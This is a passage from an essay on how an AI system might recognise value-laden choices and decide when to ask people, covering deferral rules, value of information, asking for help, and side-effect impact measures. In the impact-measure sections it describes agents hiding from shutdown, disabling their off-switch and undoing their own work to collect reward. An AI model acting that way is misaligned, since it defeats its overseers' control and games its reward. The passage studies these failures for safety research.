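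Edenhofer and Kowarsch give a hypothetical example that starts with the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. Governments tax carbon and subsidise renewable energy, and the cheapest energy mix turns out to include a lot of bioenergy. Growing the crops for it changes how people use land, which may release more greenhouse gases and affect food production and prices. Food security was not one of the original goals, but now it has to be. With it included, people may weigh their goals differently and could even revise the 2°C target. Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave that weighing to fair democratic procedures.

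A science-only AI could do part of this for the filter. It could show the village how long each household would wait at 1.0 and at 1.4 mg/L, and how much fluoride would seep from the buried medium into the nearest well. The villagers might then decide that 1.5 mg/L was the wrong target, or that the neighbours needed a vote. This is better than asking them to decide without knowing the consequences.

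But the map contains only the kinds of consequence that the mapmaker thought to include. A map of costs, flow rates and fluoride levels would show bone char and alumina as the same route. Edenhofer and Kowarsch write that researchers alone can hardly be aware of all the socially relevant goals, means and consequences, so they want a dialogue with the public from the start. They don't trust even human researchers, who presumably know what people in general care about, to draw the map alone.

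### Too many choices to pass on

Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown think deferral fails even with good mapmakers. Their objection appears in a chapter on climate science advising in the 2017 book *Exploring Inductive Risk*. According to Hicks's review of the book, they object to the pragmatic-enlightened model and to the "honest broker", the political scientist Roger Pielke's model of a good adviser. Under both models, scientists would hand value-laden decisions to policymakers. Havstad and Brown reply that "choice amplification" makes it impossible to navigate the possible policy pathways without making value-laden decisions on the way.

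The six choices in the filter example, with two options each, allow 64 possible filters. Twenty such choices would allow more than a million. No village could compare that many, so the AI has to reduce them to a handful, and it needs some basis for deciding which to keep.

The AI could discard any design that another design beats on some measure and equals on all the others, but this basis is only apparently neutral. If bone char were one cent cheaper than alumina and equal on every other measure, the AI would discard every design that used alumina. The upper village would then receive a list of filters that several of its families refuse to drink from.

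The AI could also ask the village about each choice separately. Twenty yes-or-no questions are much more manageable than a million designs, and this works well when the choices don't affect one another. In engineering they often do; a slower filter, for instance, might need more medium, which would leave more waste to bury near somebody's well. So the number of combinations seems to matter less than it first appears, but only for choices that a designer can separate.

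Brown's later survey puts more weight on how early the choices come. Long before scientists judge a final hypothesis, they have made many intermediate decisions about data, methods and assumptions, each with its own risk of error. The consequences of these decisions may differ from those of the final one, so telling scientists how cautious to be at the end doesn't settle the earlier decisions. Brown concludes that scientists might defer a small subset of their value-laden decisions, but not all. *Climate science advice and values*, a thesis on the pragmatic-enlightened model and the IPCC, likewise attributes the model's failure to complexity and to the value judgements in each decision, though it describes research on how to involve the people affected as somewhat hopeful.

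### Choices hidden inside climate models

Winsberg gives a more detailed account of how early choices escape notice. Climate scientists predict future warming with computer models, and limited computing power forces them to simplify. They choose which physical processes to include, which equations to use, and what values to give quantities such as the amount of surrounding air that mixes into a cloud. To estimate how uncertain a prediction is, they run many models or many versions of one model, and some methods turn the spread of the results into a probability. Parker gives the example of a 90% chance that the world will warm by between 2 and 3°C this century if emissions continue at current rates.

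As Parker reconstructs it, Winsberg argues that a different history of model building would have produced a different spread and therefore a different probability. Even the order in which scientists add processes affects the result, because earlier choices restrict later ones. Scientific grounds often don't settle these choices, and Winsberg thinks that social values then do. Droughts and surface temperatures matter more to society than the average height of some pressure level in the upper air, so modellers try harder to get them right. A scientist can't correct for all this afterwards, because she would have to know how every choice had shifted the result, including choices that other people made decades ago in fields outside her own.

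This is a problem for Jeffrey's proposal, which requires that scientists can report a probability without bringing in values. Parker has two replies. The first is that convenience, rather than social values, often determines modelling choices. A team may add a process to its model because it already has the code, because its members are experts on that process, or because a leading group has added it.

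She also thinks Winsberg concentrates on figures too precise to take seriously. The IPCC usually reports broad bands. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. In 2007 it judged that warming under each emissions scenario was likely to fall between 40% below the average of the model projections and 60% above it. If the models averaged 3°C, the range would be 1.8 to 4.8°C. Somewhat different modelling choices would shift the average a little but often leave a band that wide unchanged.

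Parker says that neither reply wholly defeats Winsberg's conclusion, but that together they suggest he exaggerates how much social values influence the estimates. Her point about broad bands is useful for the AI too. If the AI reported only that the filter was "likely" to leach nothing harmful, its report would be the same whether its estimate was 80% or 72%. But a village with a cut-off of 75% could no longer tell whether the filter met it.

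Her point about convenience is less reassuring. Modellers may make a choice without social values in mind, but people may still care about it. Suppose the AI simulates leaching with existing software, and the software has no code for the metal that makes water taste bitter. The simulation will then leave out how the villagers' water tastes, even though nobody weighed their enjoyment of it against the work of writing more code. If Parker is right that modellers make many of these choices for convenience, the choices may well be harder to notice than Winsberg's account suggests, since no one had to think about values when making them.

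### Where deferral works

Brown reports a near consensus among philosophers who specialise in science and values that the value-free ideal is untenable. He surveys defences of the ideal published since Betz's and finds that they generally fail. Brown is himself involved in the dispute, and he acknowledges that new defences keep appearing. But the philosopher Ahmad Elabbar also describes general agreement among philosophers that scientists must appeal to ethical or social values to justify how much evidence they demand. Philosophers still disagree about whether advisory bodies should vary that standard from case to case or keep it fixed and high.

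Scientists may still be able to hand over some value judgements. Brown says that hedging or deferring is sometimes best, and objects only to the idea that scientists can know this before they look at the case. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter by the philosopher David Frank in *Exploring Inductive Risk*, sets out when Jeffrey's approach can succeed. The choice of method has to add little uncertainty, and scientists and decision makers must be unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the result. Frank argues that climate science does not meet these conditions.

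The leaching choice comes closer to meeting them. A laboratory can soak the medium in water and measure what comes out, which involves far fewer hidden choices than a climate model. Misunderstanding is a more serious worry. A villager who hears "80% safe" might think the filter leaches a fifth of the time, or that one person in five will fall ill, but the figure describes how sure the AI is about every filter of this design. If the AI explains the figure well and reports how it changes with the method, the village could probably make the remaining decision itself. But this only works if somebody has already recognised that declaring the filter safe is a decision for the village.

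### Choices that scientists failed to notice

Rudner's argument doesn't help much in recognising such decisions, because it applies to almost every hypothesis that a scientist accepts. *The scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016), a blog post about an exchange between Havstad and Brown, reports that Havstad herself raised this worry. She objected that inductive risk is everywhere, so it doesn't separate the cases where scientists need to discuss values from those where nothing contentious is at stake. She wanted a way to identify the extremely risky decisions. Step 5 of the argument about the two villages had a similar result, a detector that flags everything.

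Scientists could sort the cases using their knowledge of people, but they don't seem to do so reliably. Hicks's review describes clinical trials that count a patient as having a bad outcome if any of several things happens, such as death, a non-fatal heart attack or a return to hospital. A treatment could then look successful because it prevented many non-fatal heart attacks, even if it slightly increased deaths. Everyone who designs a trial knows that people care more about dying than about going back to hospital, but the combined measure counts the two equally. Another contributor to the book examines research on chemicals that interfere with hormones, where the term "demasculinization" reinforces assumptions about sex and gender. The researchers who use the term may not intend this.

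Assessments that review a whole field offer similar examples. Edenhofer and Kowarsch, following Pielke, warn that researchers who leave one-sided value assumptions unstated can become "stealth issue advocates" without meaning to. Elabbar (2023) compares the scientists who write assessments to museum curators and argues that ethical and political values affect their judgement in more ways than even philosophers who study value judgements typically recognise.

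This evidence is limited because it consists mostly of philosophers' readings of particular cases, often long after the event, and none of these works measures how often scientists overlook a value-laden choice. Some scientists may have noticed a choice and kept quiet because they wanted a particular result or thought values had no place in a technical report. The people who eventually pointed out the choices also used their knowledge of what people care about. So these cases suggest that such knowledge is not enough to detect value-laden choices, but they give no reason to think a detector could work without it.

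Scientists often seem to miss value judgements because nothing prompts them to look. A customary significance level, a standard outcome measure or a piece of inherited code looks like an ordinary technical matter, so a busy scientist has no particular reason to question it. The engineer who designs the village's filter knows that people dislike bitter water, but she will still miss the choice if it was already built into her software when she started work. An AI with an excellent model of the villagers would miss it too unless something prompted it to consult that model.

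## Can a system's own uncertainty tell it when to ask?

If people overlook value-laden choices because nothing prompts them to look, an AI needs a prompt, and the most obvious one is its own uncertainty. A system that is 55% sure of its answer has a reason to consult somebody, which a system that is 99% sure seems to lack. In deferral by uncertainty, the system estimates how likely it is to be wrong and asks a person whenever the estimate is above a threshold. It can make the estimate from technical data alone, so the method looks value-agnostic apart from the choice of threshold.

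### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for a machine that sorts things into categories and may decline to answer. Let p be the chance that the machine's best answer is wrong, c the loss from a wrong answer, and d the loss from asking a person, who we assume always answers correctly. The expected loss is pc if the machine answers and d if it asks, so asking is better when pc > d, or equivalently when p > d/c.

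If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as asking a question, the machine should ask whenever its chance of error is above 10%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two categories, where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a question. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and asks in between. It doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because it would answer "yes" either way.

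Rough probability estimates are good enough unless they are close to the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people usually lack in real problems. It also cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates contain large errors. Such errors can make a machine confident in a wrong answer, so it won't ask.

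The costs, c and d, are harder to get than the probabilities because setting them requires judgements about people. As with inductive risk, c depends on how badly a mistake would hurt the villagers, and d on how much they mind being interrupted. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) warns that designing a cost function for each problem may not be feasible, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says the costs are usually unknown in practice.

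The simplest version of the rule uses the same c and d for every choice, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that picking the worse housing for the fluoride filter is half as bad as having to ask a question. Then d/c is 2, and since no probability can exceed 1, the AI never asks about the housing. If a false assurance about leaching is as bad as 50 questions, the AI asks whenever its chance of error is above 2%. The rule can easily accommodate such differences, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for declining to answer varies from case to case. But somebody has to supply the values, and anyone who can rate a mistake about leaching at 50 questions and one about the housing at half a question has already done most of the detector's job, which is to recognise the choices people would care about.

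### The filter at 90% confidence

In the filter example, an AI that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% asks about the housing (55%) and the leaching claim (80%). The housing question is needless. The AI doesn't ask about the medium, the fluoride level or the disposal of the waste, so it misses three of the four value-laden choices.

A different threshold doesn't solve the problem:

**Constructed example: the six choices under five thresholds, using the invented confidence figures given earlier.**

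| The AI asks when its confidence is below | Choices it asks about | Needless questions | Missed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Housing | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | Housing, leaching | 1 | 3 |
| 96% | Housing, leaching, disposal | 1 | 2 |
| 98.5% | Housing, leaching, disposal, fluoride level | 1 | 1 |
| 99.5% | All six | 2 | 0 |

The AI can't ask about the choice of medium without asking about everything, because it is exactly as sure about the medium as about the error tolerance in its simulation. The counts depend on invented figures and don't measure how often real detectors fail. But whatever the particular figures, the AI doesn't ask about bone char, because it is sure, correctly, that both media perform equally well.

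The AI may also ask the wrong question. At a threshold of 96%, it asks about disposing of the spent medium, but it does so because it is unsure how much fluoride will seep into the groundwater. A hydrologist could answer that, and the AI would then be confident enough to go ahead without anyone having asked the neighbours whether they accept the risk.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about what people want

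An AI can be nearly certain of its predictions about the filter and know nothing about what the village wants, as with the two fluoride levels. More experiments reduce its uncertainty about facts, but they don't reduce its uncertainty about what people want unless the experiments are on people.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that manage files, calendars and purchases. An agent that asks which of two files with the same name the user means is missing a fact, while one that asks whether it may permanently delete a file is missing permission, and may need to ask even when it knows every fact. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on exactly how it should respond, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So people also find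 it hard to separate missing facts from missing permission, although three students are a small sample.

A designer could try to give a science-only AI some uncertainty about what people want. If the AI knows nothing about people, it might give each option equal odds of being the one they prefer. It would then be as unsure as possible about every choice whose options differ, and would ask about all of them, as in step 5 of the argument about the two villages. Odds that varied sensibly from choice to choice, low for the housing and high for the medium, would be a human model.

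### Learning where a person does better

Chow's rule assumes that the person always answers correctly. Learning to defer drops this assumption. Developers train a model on cases with both the correct answer and an expert's answer, and the model learns to hand over the cases where the expert does better. In principle, this could prompt questions that the model's confidence alone would not, because its confidence can be fairly high even when the expert is more accurate.

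An early paper on the method, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. A network working alone identified 79.28% of the test images correctly. The simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the categories it knew and guessed at random on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, the model that had learned to defer was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one that deferred when its confidence was low. When the expert knew fewer or more categories, the two did about equally well. In another test, a model trained by an older method learned never to defer. Its errors on the training data fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so during training the expert never seemed worth consulting.

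*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to choosing what information the expert should see. The system is designed to minimise its prediction errors plus the fees for experts and information. For the leaching question, such a system might learn to consult a toxicologist and pay for a laboratory reading to send them.

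However, a model needs correct answers to learn that somebody else does better, such as the right label for an image of a bicycle. If developers score the filter AI on its technical predictions, the villagers will never outperform it on the choice of medium, because its prediction there is already right, and it will learn to make that choice without asking them. If developers instead scored it on whether past villages accepted its filters, it would learn to defer on bone char, but only because it had trained on records of what people accept, which would give it a human model.

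### Asking when several options stay plausible

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of answers in place of a single one, and promises that the set will include the right answer a chosen share of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The robot then works as follows:

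1. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a confidence to each option.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence is above a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

Developers set the cut-off using earlier examples with known answers, typically 400. For each example, they look up how much confidence the model gave to the correct option. If they want the robot to succeed 90% of the time, they choose a cut-off that the correct option exceeds in about 90% of the examples. With a cut-off of 20%, a robot that gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one keeps both options and asks for help. If it gives them 85% and 10%, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl. Ren and colleagues report that their method needed 10–24%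 less human help than the alternatives they tested.

The guarantee holds only on average, over new cases that resemble the examples. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) notes that, in a similar system, the only answer left in a set may still be wrong. A robot could meet its 90% target and still fail every time it encounters a rare kind of bowl.

Ren and colleagues' method also assumes that the robot can carry out any step it picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this weakness. Its robot predicts the results of several possible movements, describes each result in words, and adds "none of the above" to the list. If several descriptions fit the instruction, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over and show it how. This lets the robot tell an unclear instruction from its own lack of skill, which it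 couldn't do from a single confidence score. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods that take the model's confidence at face value.

For the filter, conformal prediction has one advantage over the 90% rule, which is that it concerns which option is right. The technical data leave bone char and alumina tied, so both would stay in the set and the AI would ask. But the two error tolerances are also tied, the two housings are nearly tied, and a design with 1,000 small choices may contain hundreds of ties that nobody minds. The robots avoid this problem because their language models have learned from human writing what people usually mean by an instruction, and because people labelled the correct options in the examples. In Yuan and colleagues' work, the end user provides the labels.

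### What an answer is worth

A different approach is to ask only when the answer might lead to a better decision. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing instead of after. With U for the utility of an outcome, meaning a number for how good it is, the formula is

E[max U] − max E[U].

The value of asking a question is the average result if the system hears the answer and then picks the best action, minus the best average result it can get by picking now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

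In the filter example, suppose bone char is slightly cheaper than alumina. An alumina filter is worth 9 to any village. A bone char filter is worth 10 to a village that accepts it and nothing to one that refuses to drink the water. The AI thinks there is a 20% chance that this village objects. If it chooses without asking, bone char gives an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it picks alumina and gets 9. If it asks first, it can use bone char in the 80% of cases where nobody objects and alumina in the rest, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. Asking raises the average by 0.8, so the AI should ask if the burden of asking is less than that.

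Now suppose the AI's utility counts cost and fluoride but not whether anyone objects. The bone char filter then has a utility of 10 whatever the village thinks. The AI gets 10 if it chooses now, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 if it asks first. Asking gains nothing, so if asking has even a slight downside, the AI will build the bone char filter without asking.

The same holds for any consequence that the utility ignores. If U gives each action the same score whatever the answer is, the same action always comes out best, and the two terms of the formula are equal. This is true however uncertain the AI is. It could know that half of all villages object to bone char and still see no reason to find out about this one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that asking can't have positive value if the answer wouldn't change the agent's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the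 value of its later actions. The mention of authorisation suggests a remedy, since a builder could forbid the AI to use certain materials without permission, but she would have to decide which ones.

Even a system whose utility does include the objection may make a value-laden choice without asking. If bone char and alumina cost the same, as in the original example, both are worth 10 to a village with no objections. The AI can't do better than alumina, so it uses alumina without asking anyone. The upper village might be content with that, but the AI has made the choice for it.

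Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the method on the language models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They criticise confidence thresholds because they ignore what is at stake and need retuning for every task. One test mixed two guessing games. In the first, the model had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct answer scored 1. In the second, it had to diagnose a patient from a list of 15 diseases, and a correct answer scored 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information method reached a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

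These results support using stakes to decide when to ask, but the experimenters supplied the stakes. Dong and colleagues decided that a diagnosis was worth ten animals, and the method used that figure well. Their system also relied on a language model to estimate what a user might want and how she would probably answer each question. An AI that knows only science would have neither the figure nor the estimates.

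### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

None of this shows how often a system would have to ask to stay safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a situation in each of many rounds. It either acts by itself or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Every action has some chance of causing irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in each round. Plaut and colleagues want the agent to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

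If the share of rounds in which an agent asks its mentor a question shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case the agent is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. There are more sections than the agent has questions, so it has to guess in most of them.

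Even a small risk per mistake makes disaster very likely when an agent makes enough mistakes. Suppose the agent guesses wrong half the time over a million rounds, and each mistake has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of its 500,000 mistakes causes one is about 4 in a million.

The agent can safely ask less often over time if two conditions hold. First, the mentor's choices must follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Second, similar situations must call for similar actions, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, using it in another must add risk at most in proportion to the distance between the two. The agent can then learn a rule from the mentor's answers and ask for help whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has not shown it in a similar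 enough situation. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both go to zero.

An agent's questions may become rarer only very slowly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier result to agents that also pursue a reward in a world where some actions have permanent effects. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions in T rounds grows no faster than T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, that limit is about 32,000 questions in a million rounds when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is barely an improvement on asking at a constant rate. They add that their algorithm must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which is like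 having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that nobody knows how to build one.

The agent in this model never observes how much risk an action carries, so it can learn what counts as harm only from what the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues don't assume that the mentor is right, and they measure the agent only against him. If he comes from the lower village and uses bone char without thinking about it, an agent that uses bone char everywhere fully meets the standard. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for a different design, in which a Bayesian agent returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. While acting on its own, the agent won't bring about any given event that is simple to describe until a mentor has done so. That would keep the agent from using bone char only until a mentor did.

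The measure of distance also depends on values. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the situations would have to place them far apart. Similarly, a description good enough for the upper village has to place a bone char filter far from an alumina filter that performs identically. The agent needs correct distances, even if it doesn't understand the description. Chemistry can't supply those distances, just as it couldn't rank the choices for a detector.

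### Where the error is the harm

Uncertainty is most useful when people care about a choice mainly because the system might be wrong. In the leaching case, nobody wants the filter to leach, and the danger to the villagers grows with the AI's chance of error. Many questions in engineering and medicine seem similar, such as whether a bridge will hold or a diagnosis is correct. The builder still has to judge how much worse a false assurance is than a question, but that judgement can be rough. At 80% confidence, Chow's rule has the AI ask if a false assurance is more than five times as bad as a question, so it gives the same answer whether the true figure is 20 or 2,000.

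For such choices, the AI is also right to stop asking as the evidence improves. Suppose further tests make it 99.5% confident, up from 80%, that nothing harmful leaches out. The chance of a false assurance then falls from one in five to one in 200, and the village has much less reason to want a say. But better groundwater data could also raise the AI's confidence in its seepage prediction from 95% to 99.5%. An AI that asks only when its confidence is below 96% would then stop asking about the waste disposal too, even if the data had only confirmed its original prediction and the same amount of fluoride was going to reach the neighbours' well.

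## Can the size or permanence of an effect show that it matters?

An AI with no doubts left about the seepage still has its prediction of how much fluoride will reach the neighbours' well. It could ask the village because of that prediction, on the grounds that the effect is large or that nobody could undo it. AI safety researchers have developed impact measures that score effects in this way, though for a different purpose. They subtract the score from an agent's reward, so that the agent avoids needless damage while it does its task:

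reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how much s differs from s′, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight that difference gets relative to the task.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest that a high score could also signal that the designer should give feedback. They don't test the idea, but it turns any impact measure into a detector, with the AI asking for feedback whenever d is above a threshold. Computing d seems to take only technical predictions. The bucket of water and Shah's three desiderata suggest that no such score can be right about everything, but a detector could still be useful if it caught a good share of what people care about.

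### Counting what becomes unreachable

The simplest measure is whether the agent could get back to where it started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a gridworld, a small game on a grid of squares, to show why this fails. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either push leaves the agent on the far side of the box, unable to restore the exact starting arrangement, so both get the maximum score. Breaking one vase also scores the same as breaking a hundred. A detector built on this measure would flag cutting a pipe as readily as poisoning a well.

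Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, averages over everything the agent could still bring about:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of possible states of the world, |S| is the number of them, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x), the reachability of x from s, is the expected value of γ^N under the agent's best strategy, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to x and γ (gamma) is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in x and 0 if it can never get there. The "max" counts only losses of reachability, so a newly reachable state does not make up for a lost one.

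Suppose the AI describes the waste disposal only by whether the spent medium is in a shed, in the ground or at a distant depot, and whether the nearest well is clean or contaminated. That makes six states. With γ = 1, reachability depends only on whether the AI can get to a state at all. If the medium stays in the shed, all six states remain reachable. Once the AI has buried the medium and fluoride has seeped out, workers can still dig the medium up and move it, but the three states with a clean well can no longer be reached, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. If the AI sends the medium to the depot and workers could fetch it back, all six states remain reachable and the score is 0.

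When γ is below 1, reachability also falls after losses that people can repair slowly. If the well takes 100 steps to recover and γ is 0.99, the reachability of a clean well falls from 1 to 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

### Measuring which goals become harder

Attainable utility preservation scores an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't include what anyone really wants. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

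PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The units of reward are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by SCALE(s), the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). They then multiply the result by λ.

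Suppose the auxiliary goals are raising goats, growing vegetables and storing grain. With invented figures, leaving the medium in the shed gives them attainable values of 10, 6 and 4. Burying it near the well changes these to 5, 4 and 4. The penalty is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7, and the scale is 20, so the score is 0.35. Carting the medium away costs some money and gives values of 9.8, 5.9 and 3.9, for a score of 0.4/20, or 0.02. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the burial as a choice to ask about.

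Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. Hiding would make it better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage improvements. This drawback matters less for a detector, because people may well want a say in improvements too.

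### What to compare an effect with

Comparing the outcome with the agent's starting state also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where an agent only has to cross the room. A dish of sushi is moving towards a hungry customer, who will eat it when it arrives. Compared with the starting state, eaten sushi counts as a loss of options, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, even though its task doesn't involve the sushi.

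An inaction baseline removes this reason, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway and the meal adds nothing to the score. But it can also lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done.

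Some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent goes out shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the front door open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent takes the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. The score also depends on what the agent is assumed to do next. Turner and colleagues predict an action's delayed effects by assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent could then jump but never plan its landing. Under the same assumption, the AI would score a waste pit as though the pit would never be lined.

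A detector can avoid some of these difficulties because it doesn't have to subtract the score from a reward. An AI that only asks questions gains nothing by smashing the vase, and it can score a whole plan at once, including the lining of the pit. But the baseline still affects which questions it asks. If the AI does nothing, the villagers keep drinking water with too much fluoride. Any filter that works changes that outcome a lot, so with an inaction baseline the AI would ask about every successful design.

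The AI should probably compare the options with each other, since a value-laden decision point is a difference between options. Clean water then wouldn't count, because every acceptable filter provides it. The comparison should be direct, because scoring each option against inaction and subtracting the scores can hide differences. For example, two disposal plans that ruin different wells might get equal scores. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar problem with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaced the sushi with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same even though the sushi was gone.

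Comparing options also helps with an objection that Krakovna and colleagues raise to their own method. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the score. They suggest using following the road as the baseline, but say this is hard to define without reference to the task. Krakovna added on AXRP that "doing nothing" is not so well defined outside toy environments. Comparing driving with a spill to driving without one would register the coffee, but only if the AI has thought of the second option.

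### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on these games for 10,000 rounds each, with 20 random starts for every combination of measure and baseline.

**Whether agents behaved as intended in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues.**

| Penalty and baseline | Kept the box out of the corner | Left the sushi alone | Rescued the vase for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | Mostly | Yes |
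| Plain reversibility, starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | Only in one version |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Plain reversibility passed the sushi test only because the agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was the same for every action. Attainable utility did about as well as relative reachability, and both passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline.

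To set the strength of these agents' penalty, the experimenters tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each measure and kept the one that did best on a performance score the agents never saw. That score represented the designer's true preferences, so the results show that a good setting exists, but not that someone who didn't know the preferences could find it.

Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests with randomly generated auxiliary goals. Besides the box and vase tests, the others required the agent to avoid bumping into a pacing person, avoid disabling its own off-switch, and let a moving pallet reach somebody. Attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in all five tests, relative reachability with an inaction baseline in three, and an ordinary learning agent in two. The default was 30 random goals, but five were enough in the box test. Turner and colleagues infer that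 an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others. Otherwise, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals to find one resembling "don't have side effects".

*SafeLife*, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states, compared with dozens in a gridworld. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and an agent can disturb a living pattern just by walking past it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presents the game as a way to measure progress on side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses it to test attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, a network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent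 trained on this goal for a million steps, then on the real task with the penalty.

The tasks were to build grey patterns or remove red ones. Turner and colleagues measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which the task reward ignored. The penalised agent's side effects were 28% as large as those of an agent trained without a penalty on an easy building task, 63% as large on a building task with more green cells, and about 75% as large on the removal task. On a fourth task, in which new yellow cells appeared at random, its side effects were 39% as large and it earned 11% more reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments used for training.

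A much cruder penalty, on any cell that differed from its initial value, led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation on two of the four tasks, but also to less reward. Little moved by itself in those two tasks, so the agent caused nearly every change to the green cells. In the task with random yellow cells, the agent with the crude penalty moved erratically and usually earned no reward.

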